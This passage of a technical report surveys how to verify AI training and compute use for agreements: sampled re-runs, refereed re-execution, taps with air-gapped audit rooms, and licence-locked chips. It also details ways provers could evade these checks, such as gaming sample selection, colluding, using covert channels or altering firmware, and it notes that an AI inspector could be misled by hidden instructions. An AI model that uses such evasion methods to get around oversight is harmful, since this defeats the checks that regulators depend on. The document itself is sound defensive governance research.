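Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier re-runs a random sample of segments. Suppose that 1% of the committed segments are false and that a re-run always exposes a false one. A single random draw misses with probability 0.99. If the verifier draws 300 segments, the probability of catching at least one false segment is

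1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 1 − 0.049 = 95.1%

This result hardly depends on the length of the record. Three hundred draws work about as well on a million segments as on ten thousand. The share of false segments matters much more:

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 draws catch one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.99% | 59 |
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
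| 0.01% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

Re-running a sample of training segments is good at exposing a developer that has replaced much of its record to hide a large amount of computing, but poor at finding a few batches of forbidden data. It would also tend to miss a record glued together from genuine segments, where only the joins are false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends tests that take little compute, run on every segment, as a better defence against gluing.

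The guarantee fails if the developer learns which segments will be sampled before it commits to the record. It can then make those 300 segments genuine and falsify others, and the chance of detection drops from 95% to zero. If the developer knows only 200 of the 300 in advance, and 100 of the record's 10,000 segments are false, the chance drops to about 64%. The people who choose the sample must therefore keep it from the developer until the commitment is public.

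*OVIG* (2026) is a design for checking training that a customer has paid a provider to do. The provider first commits to the whole training process. A random draw then selects parts of it for a committee to re-run, and the provider is paid only if every re-run part passes.

Someone also has to supply the random numbers that select the sample. If a formula calculates the sample from the commitment alone, the developer can change an unimportant detail of its record, recalculate the sample, and repeat until the sample contains no false segments. In the 300-draw example, this would take about 20 attempts on average. The verifier can prevent this by adding a random number after the developer commits, provided that the verifier doesn't let the developer start again.

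### Two parties and a referee

A second party can repeat the whole job instead of a sample. If the two results match, the customer or regulator accepts them. If they differ, a referee can find out who is wrong without running the job a third time. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation, and Canetti and colleagues described a version for ordinary computer programs in 2013.

If two parties start with the same weights and end with different ones, there must be a first step at which their results differed. They had the same input to that step but produced different outputs, so at least one of them made a mistake or lied, and the referee only has to repeat that step.

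To find the first training step where the two parties' records differ, the referee compares their hashes of the weights. In a job of 1,024 steps, it starts with the hashes after step 512. If they match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Each comparison halves the range, so ten comparisons narrow 1,024 steps to one. Both parties have already committed to their hashes through a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Neither can change its answers during the search, because any change would alter that final hash.

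This method requires two honest parties to get exactly the same numbers, and with AI chips they often don't. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of the operations matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of chip divide it differently. The small discrepancies grow during training, and a single differing bit changes a hash.

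Shavit and *OVIG* both deal with this by accepting results that are close enough. But a tolerance also leaves room for cheating, and has helped researchers forge proofs of learning. Everyone could instead use the same type of chip, which *EigenAI* (2026) describes as necessary for exactly repeatable inference. Fewer outside parties could then do the check, and a fault in that chip would affect them all.

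### Recording how numbers were rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical results from different chips. The scheme involves a trainer, a client who pays for the model, an auditor who repeats the training, and a judge who settles disputes but can do only a little computing. It is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless somebody challenges it. To accuse the trainer, the auditor must find the first step where their results differ, which holds the auditor to account too.

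The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer of the model to 32 bits. Rounding removes most discrepancies between chips because they are so small, but a discrepancy can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. All other values are marked in the log for normal rounding.

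Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of Nvidia chip, with every pairing of trainer and auditor. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor's results were identical to the trainer's in every case. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

The main drawback is the amount of storage required. The compressed log for ResNet-50 takes up at least 91 megabytes per training step, or roughly 7 terabytes over the test's approximately 78,000 steps, while the model's weights take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step, but the trainer can't predict which values will need correcting.

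A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. If the trainer knows which chip the auditor uses, it can work out which values the auditor will round by copying the log, and round those in whichever direction it prefers. With *n* such values, it can choose among 2^*n* slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert a chosen backdoor, because all of those models still result from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

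The auditor also sees the model's weights. This makes it harder to find an auditor for a commercial developer, which would have to trust the auditor not to pass the weights to a competitor.

### Verde: a fixed order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a rounding log by using a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, chips can still calculate different entries of the result in parallel, but they have to add up the terms within each entry one after another. Most of the team worked at Gensyn, a company that wants to build a network of AI hardware belonging to many owners who don't trust each other.

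In Verde, the parties look for a disagreement by first comparing hashes at a limited number of checkpoints. They then re-run the interval where the hashes diverge, saving more closely spaced checkpoints, and continue until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints per round, they re-run less than 6% of the training. Using 100 reduces this to less than 1.1% but increases storage for a model with 8 billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

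The second phase finds the first operation within that step on which the parties differ, such as one matrix multiplication. If they disagree about which operation the program specifies, the referee looks it up in the agreed program. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation. The referee has to do a calculation only if they agree on the inputs but differ on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

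The fixed order slows the chips down. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time compared with Nvidia's own optimised software:

| Model and chip | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 with 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion), T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion), A100 with 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
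| Llama (8 billion), A100 with 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA only) |

Two providers also have to do the work, so in the best training case the total is 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3 times the cost of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of the same computation would cost at least 10,000 times as much as running it.

In these tests each provider used a single chip and 32-bit numbers. Frontier developers train on thousands of chips, usually with numbers that have fewer bits. Arun and colleagues left training across several chips to future work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) has since used RepOps for an auditable training run designed to give the same result on ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple chips. This required more than fixing the order of addition. For example, some processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the others had to do the same.

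In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) present a method that does not slow the developer down. They used tests to work out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This could suit a referee that has no AI chips and needs to check a single operation.

### Why one party has to be honest

Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one provider is honest. Srivastava and colleagues make the same assumption about auditors. This is a weaker assumption than an honest majority, but the guarantee fails without it. If all the providers are dishonest and disagree, Verde's referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result. If they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee checks nothing.

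If one parent company owns both providers, it can hide that it trained on forbidden data by training the model once, copying the hashes, and having each subsidiary submit them. The regulator sees two matching results and has no reason to call the referee. With the 5% risk of dishonesty used in the quorum example, common ownership raises the chance of a false match from 0.25% to 5%. The regulator may also have paid for a second run that never took place.

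Honest providers can also produce matching wrong results if they run the same faulty software. If both use a program that skips every thousandth batch of data, they get the same wrong weights and the same hashes. Arun and colleagues warn about related faults as well as collusion, giving the example of providers that use the same third-party data centre.

Exact reproducibility makes this problem worse, because the easiest way to get identical numbers is to give both providers and the referee the same library. All three could then miss an error in RepOps. A separate team could instead write its own version from the same specification. If the specification fixes the order of operations and the rounding rules, two correct versions should agree to the last bit, and a disagreement would reveal the error.

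For frontier training, it is also hard to find a second party. That party must have enough chips to repeat the run, and the developer must be willing to show it the model's weights. The few companies with that many chips are mostly the developer's competitors, or cloud companies that may have invested in the developer.

Refereed re-execution also tests only the job given to the parties. A developer can pass this test on its declared run while training another model elsewhere. Shavit's random chip inspections address this, so a regulator interested in total compute would need them, or some other count of the chips, as well as a referee.

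### Replays on the developer's own machines

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system meant to let researchers prove which data they used to train a model, so that readers can trust published results without repeating the work. It doesn't need a second set of machines. The trainer is the program that trains the model. The "prover" (more accurately, a recorder) is a program on the same machines that records the training and replays some of it. The verifier is an outside party that knows the starting weights and checks the record.

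At each training step, the recorder stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, along with hashes of the data and of the optimizer's internal state. The fingerprint is a hash of the weights multiplied by fixed random matrices, which is fast enough to compute at every step. The recorder signs each entry with a new key and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change an entry without breaking the chain.

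A random number calculated after each step determines whether the recorder replays that step. In the tests, it replayed 1% of steps. The verifier checks the signatures, the continuity of the chain and the recorded results of the replays, but doesn't re-run anything itself. Each run begins with a single-use number, and the verifier counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer can't keep restarting until the replays miss its false steps.

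Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest on two chips. Recording the largest model's training took at most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory of normal training. The system detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of training data that were large enough to matter. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint still revealed every meaningful change in the model's outputs.

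The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. If the recorder replays 1% of steps, it has about a 95% chance of replaying at least one of 300 false steps, as in the sampling example. But a replay compares only the fingerprint, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight. If a developer found a way to change some weights without affecting the fingerprint or the optimizer's state, a replay would probably miss the change.

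Running the trainer and the recorder on the same machines also removes most of the separation between them. Liu and Sharma accept this and assume that the two can collude. They rely instead on a small signing program inside the recorder. Its code is obfuscated, meaning deliberately made hard to understand, and they assume that the developer can't copy, imitate or alter the program. Their formal proofs assume a stronger protection, such as a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of what it ran. The working system uses obfuscation because it is faster.

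The developer therefore operates both the trainer and the recorder. If it extracted the signing keys, it could write a complete record of a run that never happened, and an honest verifier would accept the record. In Shavit's design, a false transcript would still have to pass a re-run on machines that the developer doesn't control. The supplier of the obfuscated program must not help the developer either, although Liu and Sharma don't discuss this.

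They also assume that the developer has only ordinary user access to the machines. A company that owns its data centre also controls the operating system and hardware, and has far more to gain from a false record than a researcher seeking a place on a leaderboard. A regulator could restore some separation by running the recorder on its own hardware. It could also put the recorder in a TEE on the developer's machines, but would then have to trust the chip maker.

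## Network taps and isolated audits between rival states

A regulator that inspects a company in its own country can usually count on its government's support. Under a treaty between rival states, a company's government may help it cheat. That government could order a chip maker to disable a logging feature and a data-centre owner to sign false records.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes how two states could check each other's data centres. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The draft treats a government and all its companies as a single prover, the party being checked. The verifier is also a government with its companies, and it may be trying to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data.

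The design assumes that the developer, cloud company and chip maker collude, so they no longer have to be independent of each other. However, it implicitly assumes that the two governments do not collude. If other countries rely on the governments' findings, the two might agree to overlook each other's violations.

### What the states would check

Total compute is too coarse a measure for the rules Cankaya has in mind. The draft's examples include reporting models during and after training, using only approved models, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. A government could run such a campaign with an approved model and no new training, so its training total would look normal.

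The design aims to collect enough evidence to identify every forward pass, including which hardware ran it and when. The equipment should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also fit existing data centres and take weeks or months to install.

### From the cable to the audit room

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Telephone companies use taps for legal surveillance, and the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. In Cankaya's design, the verifier puts a tap on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world. When a user sends a question to a chatbot on those servers, the tap copies both the question and the answer, mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic.

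1. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and calculates a hash of each group. It doesn't distinguish a chatbot's answer from any other file.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both governments receive them. Each government notes the arrival time itself. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
3. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
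4. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes an index of which hashes belong to which file or answer.

The verifier now holds commitments to everything that passed through the cable, while the data stays in the data centre. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, as with training records, and sends them into an audit room on the same site. The room is air-gapped, meaning its computers have no outside connections except the few the design controls.

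The audit room contains at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The prover supplies the data behind the selected hashes, and each cluster receives an identical copy. Each then checks the data against the hashes, re-executes the computation and tests whether it followed the rules. If the clusters agree, they send a short answer out of the room. It normally contains only the hashes they checked, but after a violation it could identify the suspicious ones.

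If the prover can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, the prover fails the audit. If re-execution gives a different result, the prover may have lied or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate. If the clusters disagree, no answer leaves the room and the two sides also investigate. A malicious verifier could make its cluster disagree on purpose to leak information, since even a missing answer can convey one bit. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

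The prover could defeat the arrangement by running a second cable around the tap. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, the site's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio and sound signals and send the verifier only alarms.

### Why recording is separate from judging

The tap handles all the prover's confidential traffic, so a flaw in it could expose all of that traffic. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to be fixed and too simple to hack. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer helped someone build a weapon takes complex software, possibly including another AI model, and complex software has more flaws. In the audit room, that software handles only a small sample of the data, under guard. It can also run slowly, whereas the tap has to keep up with the traffic.

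The separation also lets the verifier re-examine old records with new software, so a prover that disguises a banned use today also has to get past tests written later. If the states agree on new rules, they can change the software in the audit room without changing the taps.

Data can be re-examined only while the prover still has it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of storing prompts and answers for a month on the order of 0.01% of the cost of generating them. The taps cover much more than prompts and answers, however. Cankaya assumes when estimating costs that total traffic is at most 100 times larger, which would raise the storage figure to about 1%. Privacy may limit storage time more than cost does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping users' data for perhaps a few days, which would protect their privacy better but leave little time for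 new tests.

### Computers that only one side trusts

Cankaya advises against the alternative of building a single inspection chip that both states trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The circuit layout stays the same, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to develop electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

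Each side uses computers it trusts, and both sides inspect the simple optical parts between the computers. One part is a splitter, which copies a light signal and can consist of two glass fibres fused together. An inspector can use a microscope to check it for tampering. Another part is a data diode, which lets signals through in only one direction.

These parts let the prover control what the verifier's tap sends out. A splitter gives the prover a copy of every message so it can check the contents. The tap could still hide information in the timing or in slight variations of the light. To remove this hidden information, the prover's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then forwards it in batches or at random times. Because the prover could change the message in the process, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device for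 comparison.

Re-executing a large model takes AI chips, which are too complex to secure in this way. Cankaya has each side use a small trusted computer, the "instructor", to manage untrusted AI chips, the "executor". The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, so the executor has no answer to copy and has to do the calculation. The instructor then compares the two results.

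This precaution is weaker if the prover's companies made the AI chips, because the prover also supplies the inputs and could hide the expected result in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that backdoors could compromise tests on the prover's type of chip. One remedy is for the prover to convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware.

Re-execution also has to reproduce the original chips' rounding. Cankaya's method records what determines the order of operations, including the chip model, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the number of requests processed together. A program can then imitate the original chip's arithmetic on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but has not yet optimised the program for speed.

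All three clusters must agree before an answer leaves the audit room, so the verifier can't receive a false all-clear unless its own cluster endorses it. The prover's cluster can likewise refuse to endorse a message that reveals too much. A third party that colluded with one side could block an answer but couldn't forge one.

Cankaya counts a processor as trusted only if the state relying on it made it domestically. A state without a chip industry would therefore have to borrow an ally's hardware for its trusted computer and rely on that ally not to help the prover.

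### Deterrence and false alarms

A perfect record of every computation would be extremely hard to guarantee against a major government. Cankaya relies on a weaker goal from cryptography, described by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, which assumes that the cheat wants to avoid discovery. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a government would lose ten times what it hopes to gain, a detection chance above 10% is enough. The government could improve its odds by practising on a secret replica of the equipment, but it would still have to defeat every layer of defence at each attempt.

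The calculation assumes that a failed check leads to an accusation. But a software error, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, can also cause a hash mismatch. The verifier can't excuse every mismatch, because the prover could then pass off cheating as a malfunction, but if it excuses none, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but doesn't specify one.

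*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes some possible steps. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases ask the prover to turn off some of its clusters. To find out whether a company cheated alone or with state backing, the agreement could require governments to report violations on their territory. A government that failed to report a violation it should have noticed would itself come under suspicion.

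### Six layers of verification

Network taps are one of six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
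| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips or servers | Analysis is unsolved, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

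The strongest taps described in the paper would record data moving between individual AI chips or servers. At 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in one to ten seconds, so it could store only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to use such data to confirm that the chips ran only the declared program.

Cankaya avoids much of this by tapping only the slower cable around a group of servers. The group can be as small as a few hundred AI chips for inference, but for training it may have to include the entire cluster; otherwise, the verifier has to tap the much faster links inside the cluster. The design is therefore closer to practical use for checking chatbots than for checking the large training runs that compute thresholds target.

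A prover might also send signals past the tap by radio or through a power line. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte set of model weights would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry a 1,000-character answer every eight seconds, or about 10,800 a day. Other checks would have to detect the undeclared work on the chips.

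**Analogue sensors.** Power meters and similar sensors, like the current clamp Gargiulo and Kulp tested, let the verifier measure activity without relying on the owner's software. In one version in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier counts the hours chips are active, then converts the declared work from FLOP to chip-hours, the reverse of the earlier conversion, to find how many of the active hours it explains.

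Suppose the prover declares 3.6 × 10^25 operations on chips that can perform 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. At 50% utilisation, this work would take 20 million chip-hours. If the sensors count 25 million, 5 million are unexplained. But at 40% utilisation, the declared work would have taken all 25 million.

The paper recommends assuming high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient prover can't gain hidden capacity. To avoid accusing honest developers, the verifier could help them run their chips more efficiently. It could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work, although a prover might find ways to imitate the expected pattern.

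**Whistleblowers.** Published lists name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each participant in a hidden project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 98% with 200 participants and 18% with ten. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff, dividing the work so that few people understand it, and watching those who do.

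An employee whose phone and computer are under state surveillance can't report safely online. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that relevant staff regularly visit a building guarded by the verifier. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower's wouldn't stand out. During these visits, employees could also read their employer's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. The visits would work less well as AI takes over more research and engineering, because a secret project would need fewer people.

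Interviews can reveal a violation even if no employee volunteers information, because employees may contradict one another. Better lie detection would help, but the paper advises against developing it because governments could abuse it. Spying doesn't need the prover's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. Countries with weaker services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, provided the two hadn't agreed to protect each other.

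### One coalition against several layers

If three layers of verification each independently missed one violation in five, all three would miss the same violation less than 1% of the time. But a government can make them fail together. It might order engineers to bypass the taps and falsify the sensors in the same operation, and have its security service watch everyone involved.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the six layers as "largely independent" and argues that they reinforce each other. Defeating a technical layer takes specialists, any of whom could reveal the attempt. One academic interviewed for the paper estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, so a verifier might be able to give most of the leading ones an opportunity to report. This is a good argument against a project that needs many experts,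 but a weaker one if a small, loyal team can find one flaw and use it in every data centre.

The number of layers of verification matters less than who can interfere with the evidence. If American companies design the chips in both countries' data centres, the chips' built-in records may reassure the United States about China, but China has little reason to trust them about the United States. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on employees whom the prover's government can threaten. That government would find it harder to control a network tap made by the verifier or the verifier's own intelligence service, and these two would fail for different reasons.

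A cheating government will also look for the part of the agreement that is easiest to evade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks:

- confirming that declared computations took place as described;
- confirming that they followed the rules;
- finding undeclared work in declared data centres;
- finding undeclared data centres.

The chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest of these tasks succeeds, however good the others are. Cankaya's taps and audit rooms address the first three.

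### Data centres the verifier doesn't know about

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the design still needs a way of tracking chips that both sides trust, even if they don't have to trust the chips themselves. A government and its companies could secretly build a data centre, where the verifier would have no tap. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and had to be dealt with first, but considered it outside the draft's scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

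That is a reasonable way to divide up the research, but a government couldn't rely on the design alone. In the earlier example of Shavit's chip inspections, about 4,030 chips were enough to reach the limit within a year. If a state hid that many, perfect audits of all its other chips would find nothing wrong. Better taps would also give a cheating state more reason to build elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample, perhaps using cameras and hard-to-copy identification marks. Chips sold before the agreement are a problem, since by one estimate Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Another option is to build servers that stop working without proof of compliance, which would make hidden servers less useful.

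Chip tracking assumes that a chip maker will declare its whole output, even if its government wants to hide part of it. Cankaya's threat model had removed that assumption. If the factory is on the prover's territory, the verifier would need inspectors there or another source of information about production.

Satellite images, financial audits and data-centre suppliers' records can provide leads, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats them only as supplements. A government can hide a data centre underground or underwater, or spread training over many smaller sites. Both options require builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, which gives whistleblower programmes and intelligence services more potential sources. Methods that rely on human sources may be more useful than isolated audits for finding these sites.

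### What exists so far

By mid-2026, Cankaya's system was still a design on paper. Researchers and companies had built or tested some of its parts:

| Part | Progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products are in use | A tested version for states that distrust each other's processors |
| Filter for messages hidden in packet headers and timing | Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits |
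| Taps on the fastest links | Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying them | Evidence that optical splitting works under realistic conditions |
| Memory wiping, which fills a machine's memory with random data to leave no room for hidden programs | Amodo Design has run first experiments | Tests against determined evasion |
| AI inspector for the audit room | A demonstration distinguished training from inference using power and other readings | Reliable resistance to instructions hidden in the data |

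Cryptographic proofs called zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room, because they show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data used. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). That may be fast enough to check a small random sample, but current proofs don't reproduce AI chips' rounding exactly.

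The audit room has precedents in nuclear arms control. A system called CIVET analyses a warhead's radiation on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Cankaya's audit room would have to run far more complicated programs, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as ready to implement and the other layers that rely on people as usable at short notice, though their effectiveness is uncertain. It expects governments to be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In the one pilot it describes, the UK AI Security Institute used security features built into chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. For the unfinished technologies, it recommends more pilots,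 then attacks by expert testers, possibly including intelligence agencies, and then mass production. Cankaya's target of weeks or months covers only deployment, so a government that wanted taps quickly would have to pay for that earlier work before it had a treaty to verify.

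## Chip licences signed by several regulators

Network taps and audits can reveal forbidden computing only after it has happened. A chip that stops without an operating licence could prevent it. In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Kulp and colleagues at RAND both proposed such a system, called offline licensing. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and had asked for technical ideas to support the restrictions.

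Both groups surveyed a range of mechanisms in broad terms. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, detailed the simplest version, which a chip maker could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. The regulator doesn't need a connection to the chip and can't send it commands.

### What a licence contains

A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough for just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

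When the chip starts up, or has used its last allowance, its firmware looks for a new licence and makes four checks:

1. The licence names this chip.
2. Its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number, for instance not a negative one.
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, a copy of which is in the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's number as used, adds the cycles to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there isn't one, it only sends an error message to request another.

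Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time. A licence therefore limits how long a chip runs, whatever it computes. A regulator that wanted to cap a training run would have to convert cycles into FLOP, with the same uncertainty about utilisation as when estimating FLOP from a cloud company's bill. It also couldn't allow inference and forbid training on the same chip. Petrie aimed only to switch chips on or off, which is enough for export controls but too crude for most rules about training.

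A developer with 20,000 chips would need about 20,000 of these licences a week, so both sides would have to automate the process. For chips without an internet connection, the owner could collect their identity numbers and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. In this version, a chip loses the unused part of its licence whenever it powers off.

### Ways around the lock

Petrie describes the ways an owner might use chips without permission. The table gives the effect of each attack and the proposed defence.

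| Effect of the attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| The chip runs altered firmware, or an old version without the licence check | The chip accepts only firmware with its maker's signature, and a counter that can't go backwards rules out old versions |
| One licence works again and again | The chip keeps a list of used licences in memory that outsiders can't change |
| One licence unlocks many chips | Each chip has an identity number that is very hard to alter |
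| The meter counts too little | The chip compares several meters and cancels the remaining allowance if they disagree |
| The owner saves licences for a time when regulators refuse new ones | Regulators ask for signed proof that the chip has used its old licences before they issue more |

Petrie suggests storing the list of used licences in the same kind of memory as the firmware counter, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each licence takes one bit and the chip lasts five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days with 100 bits, or about two months with 30. Longer licences mean a longer wait before chips stop in an emergency. Alternatively, the chip could include a fresh random number in each request, and the regulator would sign a reply valid only for that number. The chip then doesn't need the list, but it has to wait for a reply every time it starts.

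An owner with the right equipment could also attack the hardware itself. Petrie accepts that a firmware lock can't prevent this, but expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips needed for frontier training. Unannounced inspections could look for signs of tampering and for missing chips.

In 2024, Nvidia's published description of its H100 chip suggested that the chip already had the most important security features. Petrie estimated that the firmware version could be ready within a year and a more secure hardware version in two to four years.

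### Regulators decide and the chip maker delivers

Petrie leaves open which organisations should approve licences, but thinks chip makers probably shouldn't, because they have a conflict of interest. A maker might approve a doubtful application to avoid the bad publicity of turning a customer down. In Petrie's scheme, the chip's owner applies directly to the regulator, which decides and signs. The chip maker only distributes the signed licences from its existing servers, so the regulator doesn't have to run servers for this.

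Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write unlimited licences. Petrie therefore suggests requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds. With nine regulators and a two-thirds threshold, a thief would need six keys.

Petrie doesn't state a non-collusion assumption, but the division of roles implies one. The scheme requires that no six of the nine regulators agree to license an owner who breaks the rules. The chip maker can't forge a licence if it only passes licences on, though it could delay one or fail to deliver it. Regulators could get round that by publishing the licences, since each licence works on only one chip.

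Requiring signatures from more regulators doesn't help if they all rely on the same false application. A front company could give a false address when applying for licences for smuggled chips, and nine honest regulators might all approve the application. At least one regulator has to check independently where the chips are, for example by inspecting a random sample.

The chip maker also writes the firmware that enforces the licences. Petrie wants auditors and researchers with no ties to chip makers to review and attack the firmware, because the makers may care more about keeping costs low and customers undisturbed. The makers could also pay outsiders who find flaws, which would give the makers a financial reason to get the design right.

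### The key that signs the firmware

The chip checks each licence against the regulators' public key, which is part of the firmware. Only the chip maker's signature on the firmware protects that key from alteration. Petrie warns that someone who stole the maker's signing key could make altered firmware appear legitimate, as could a corrupt employee who added a backdoor.

The design also lets whoever controls the firmware key replace the regulators' public key and then issue licences that the chip will accept, though Petrie doesn't say so explicitly. Requiring more regulators to sign doesn't prevent this, because the altered firmware no longer checks for their signatures.

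A six-of-nine rule can therefore fail if six regulators turn dishonest, or if one chip maker does and the owner installs its firmware. With the 5% risk per party from the earlier quorum example, a 2-of-3 quorum has a 0.725% chance of failing by itself, and adding the chip maker raises this to about 5.7%. Adding more regulators cannot bring the total below the chip maker's own 5%.

Regulators could request an attestation of each chip's firmware version. But in Petrie's description, the chip maker keeps the list of public keys for checking those attestations, so a dishonest maker could vouch for a false attestation. Regulators could also require their countersignature on every firmware release. This would work only if something outside the firmware checked their signatures, since a new release could otherwise remove the requirement.

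An honest chip maker can cause the same failure by accident. If it signs a flawed release, an owner can keep using that release on any chip whose counter still allows it. A release signed with the firmware key could also stop chips that have permission, because it would reject every genuine licence if it contained the wrong regulators' key.

### Keys built into the circuit

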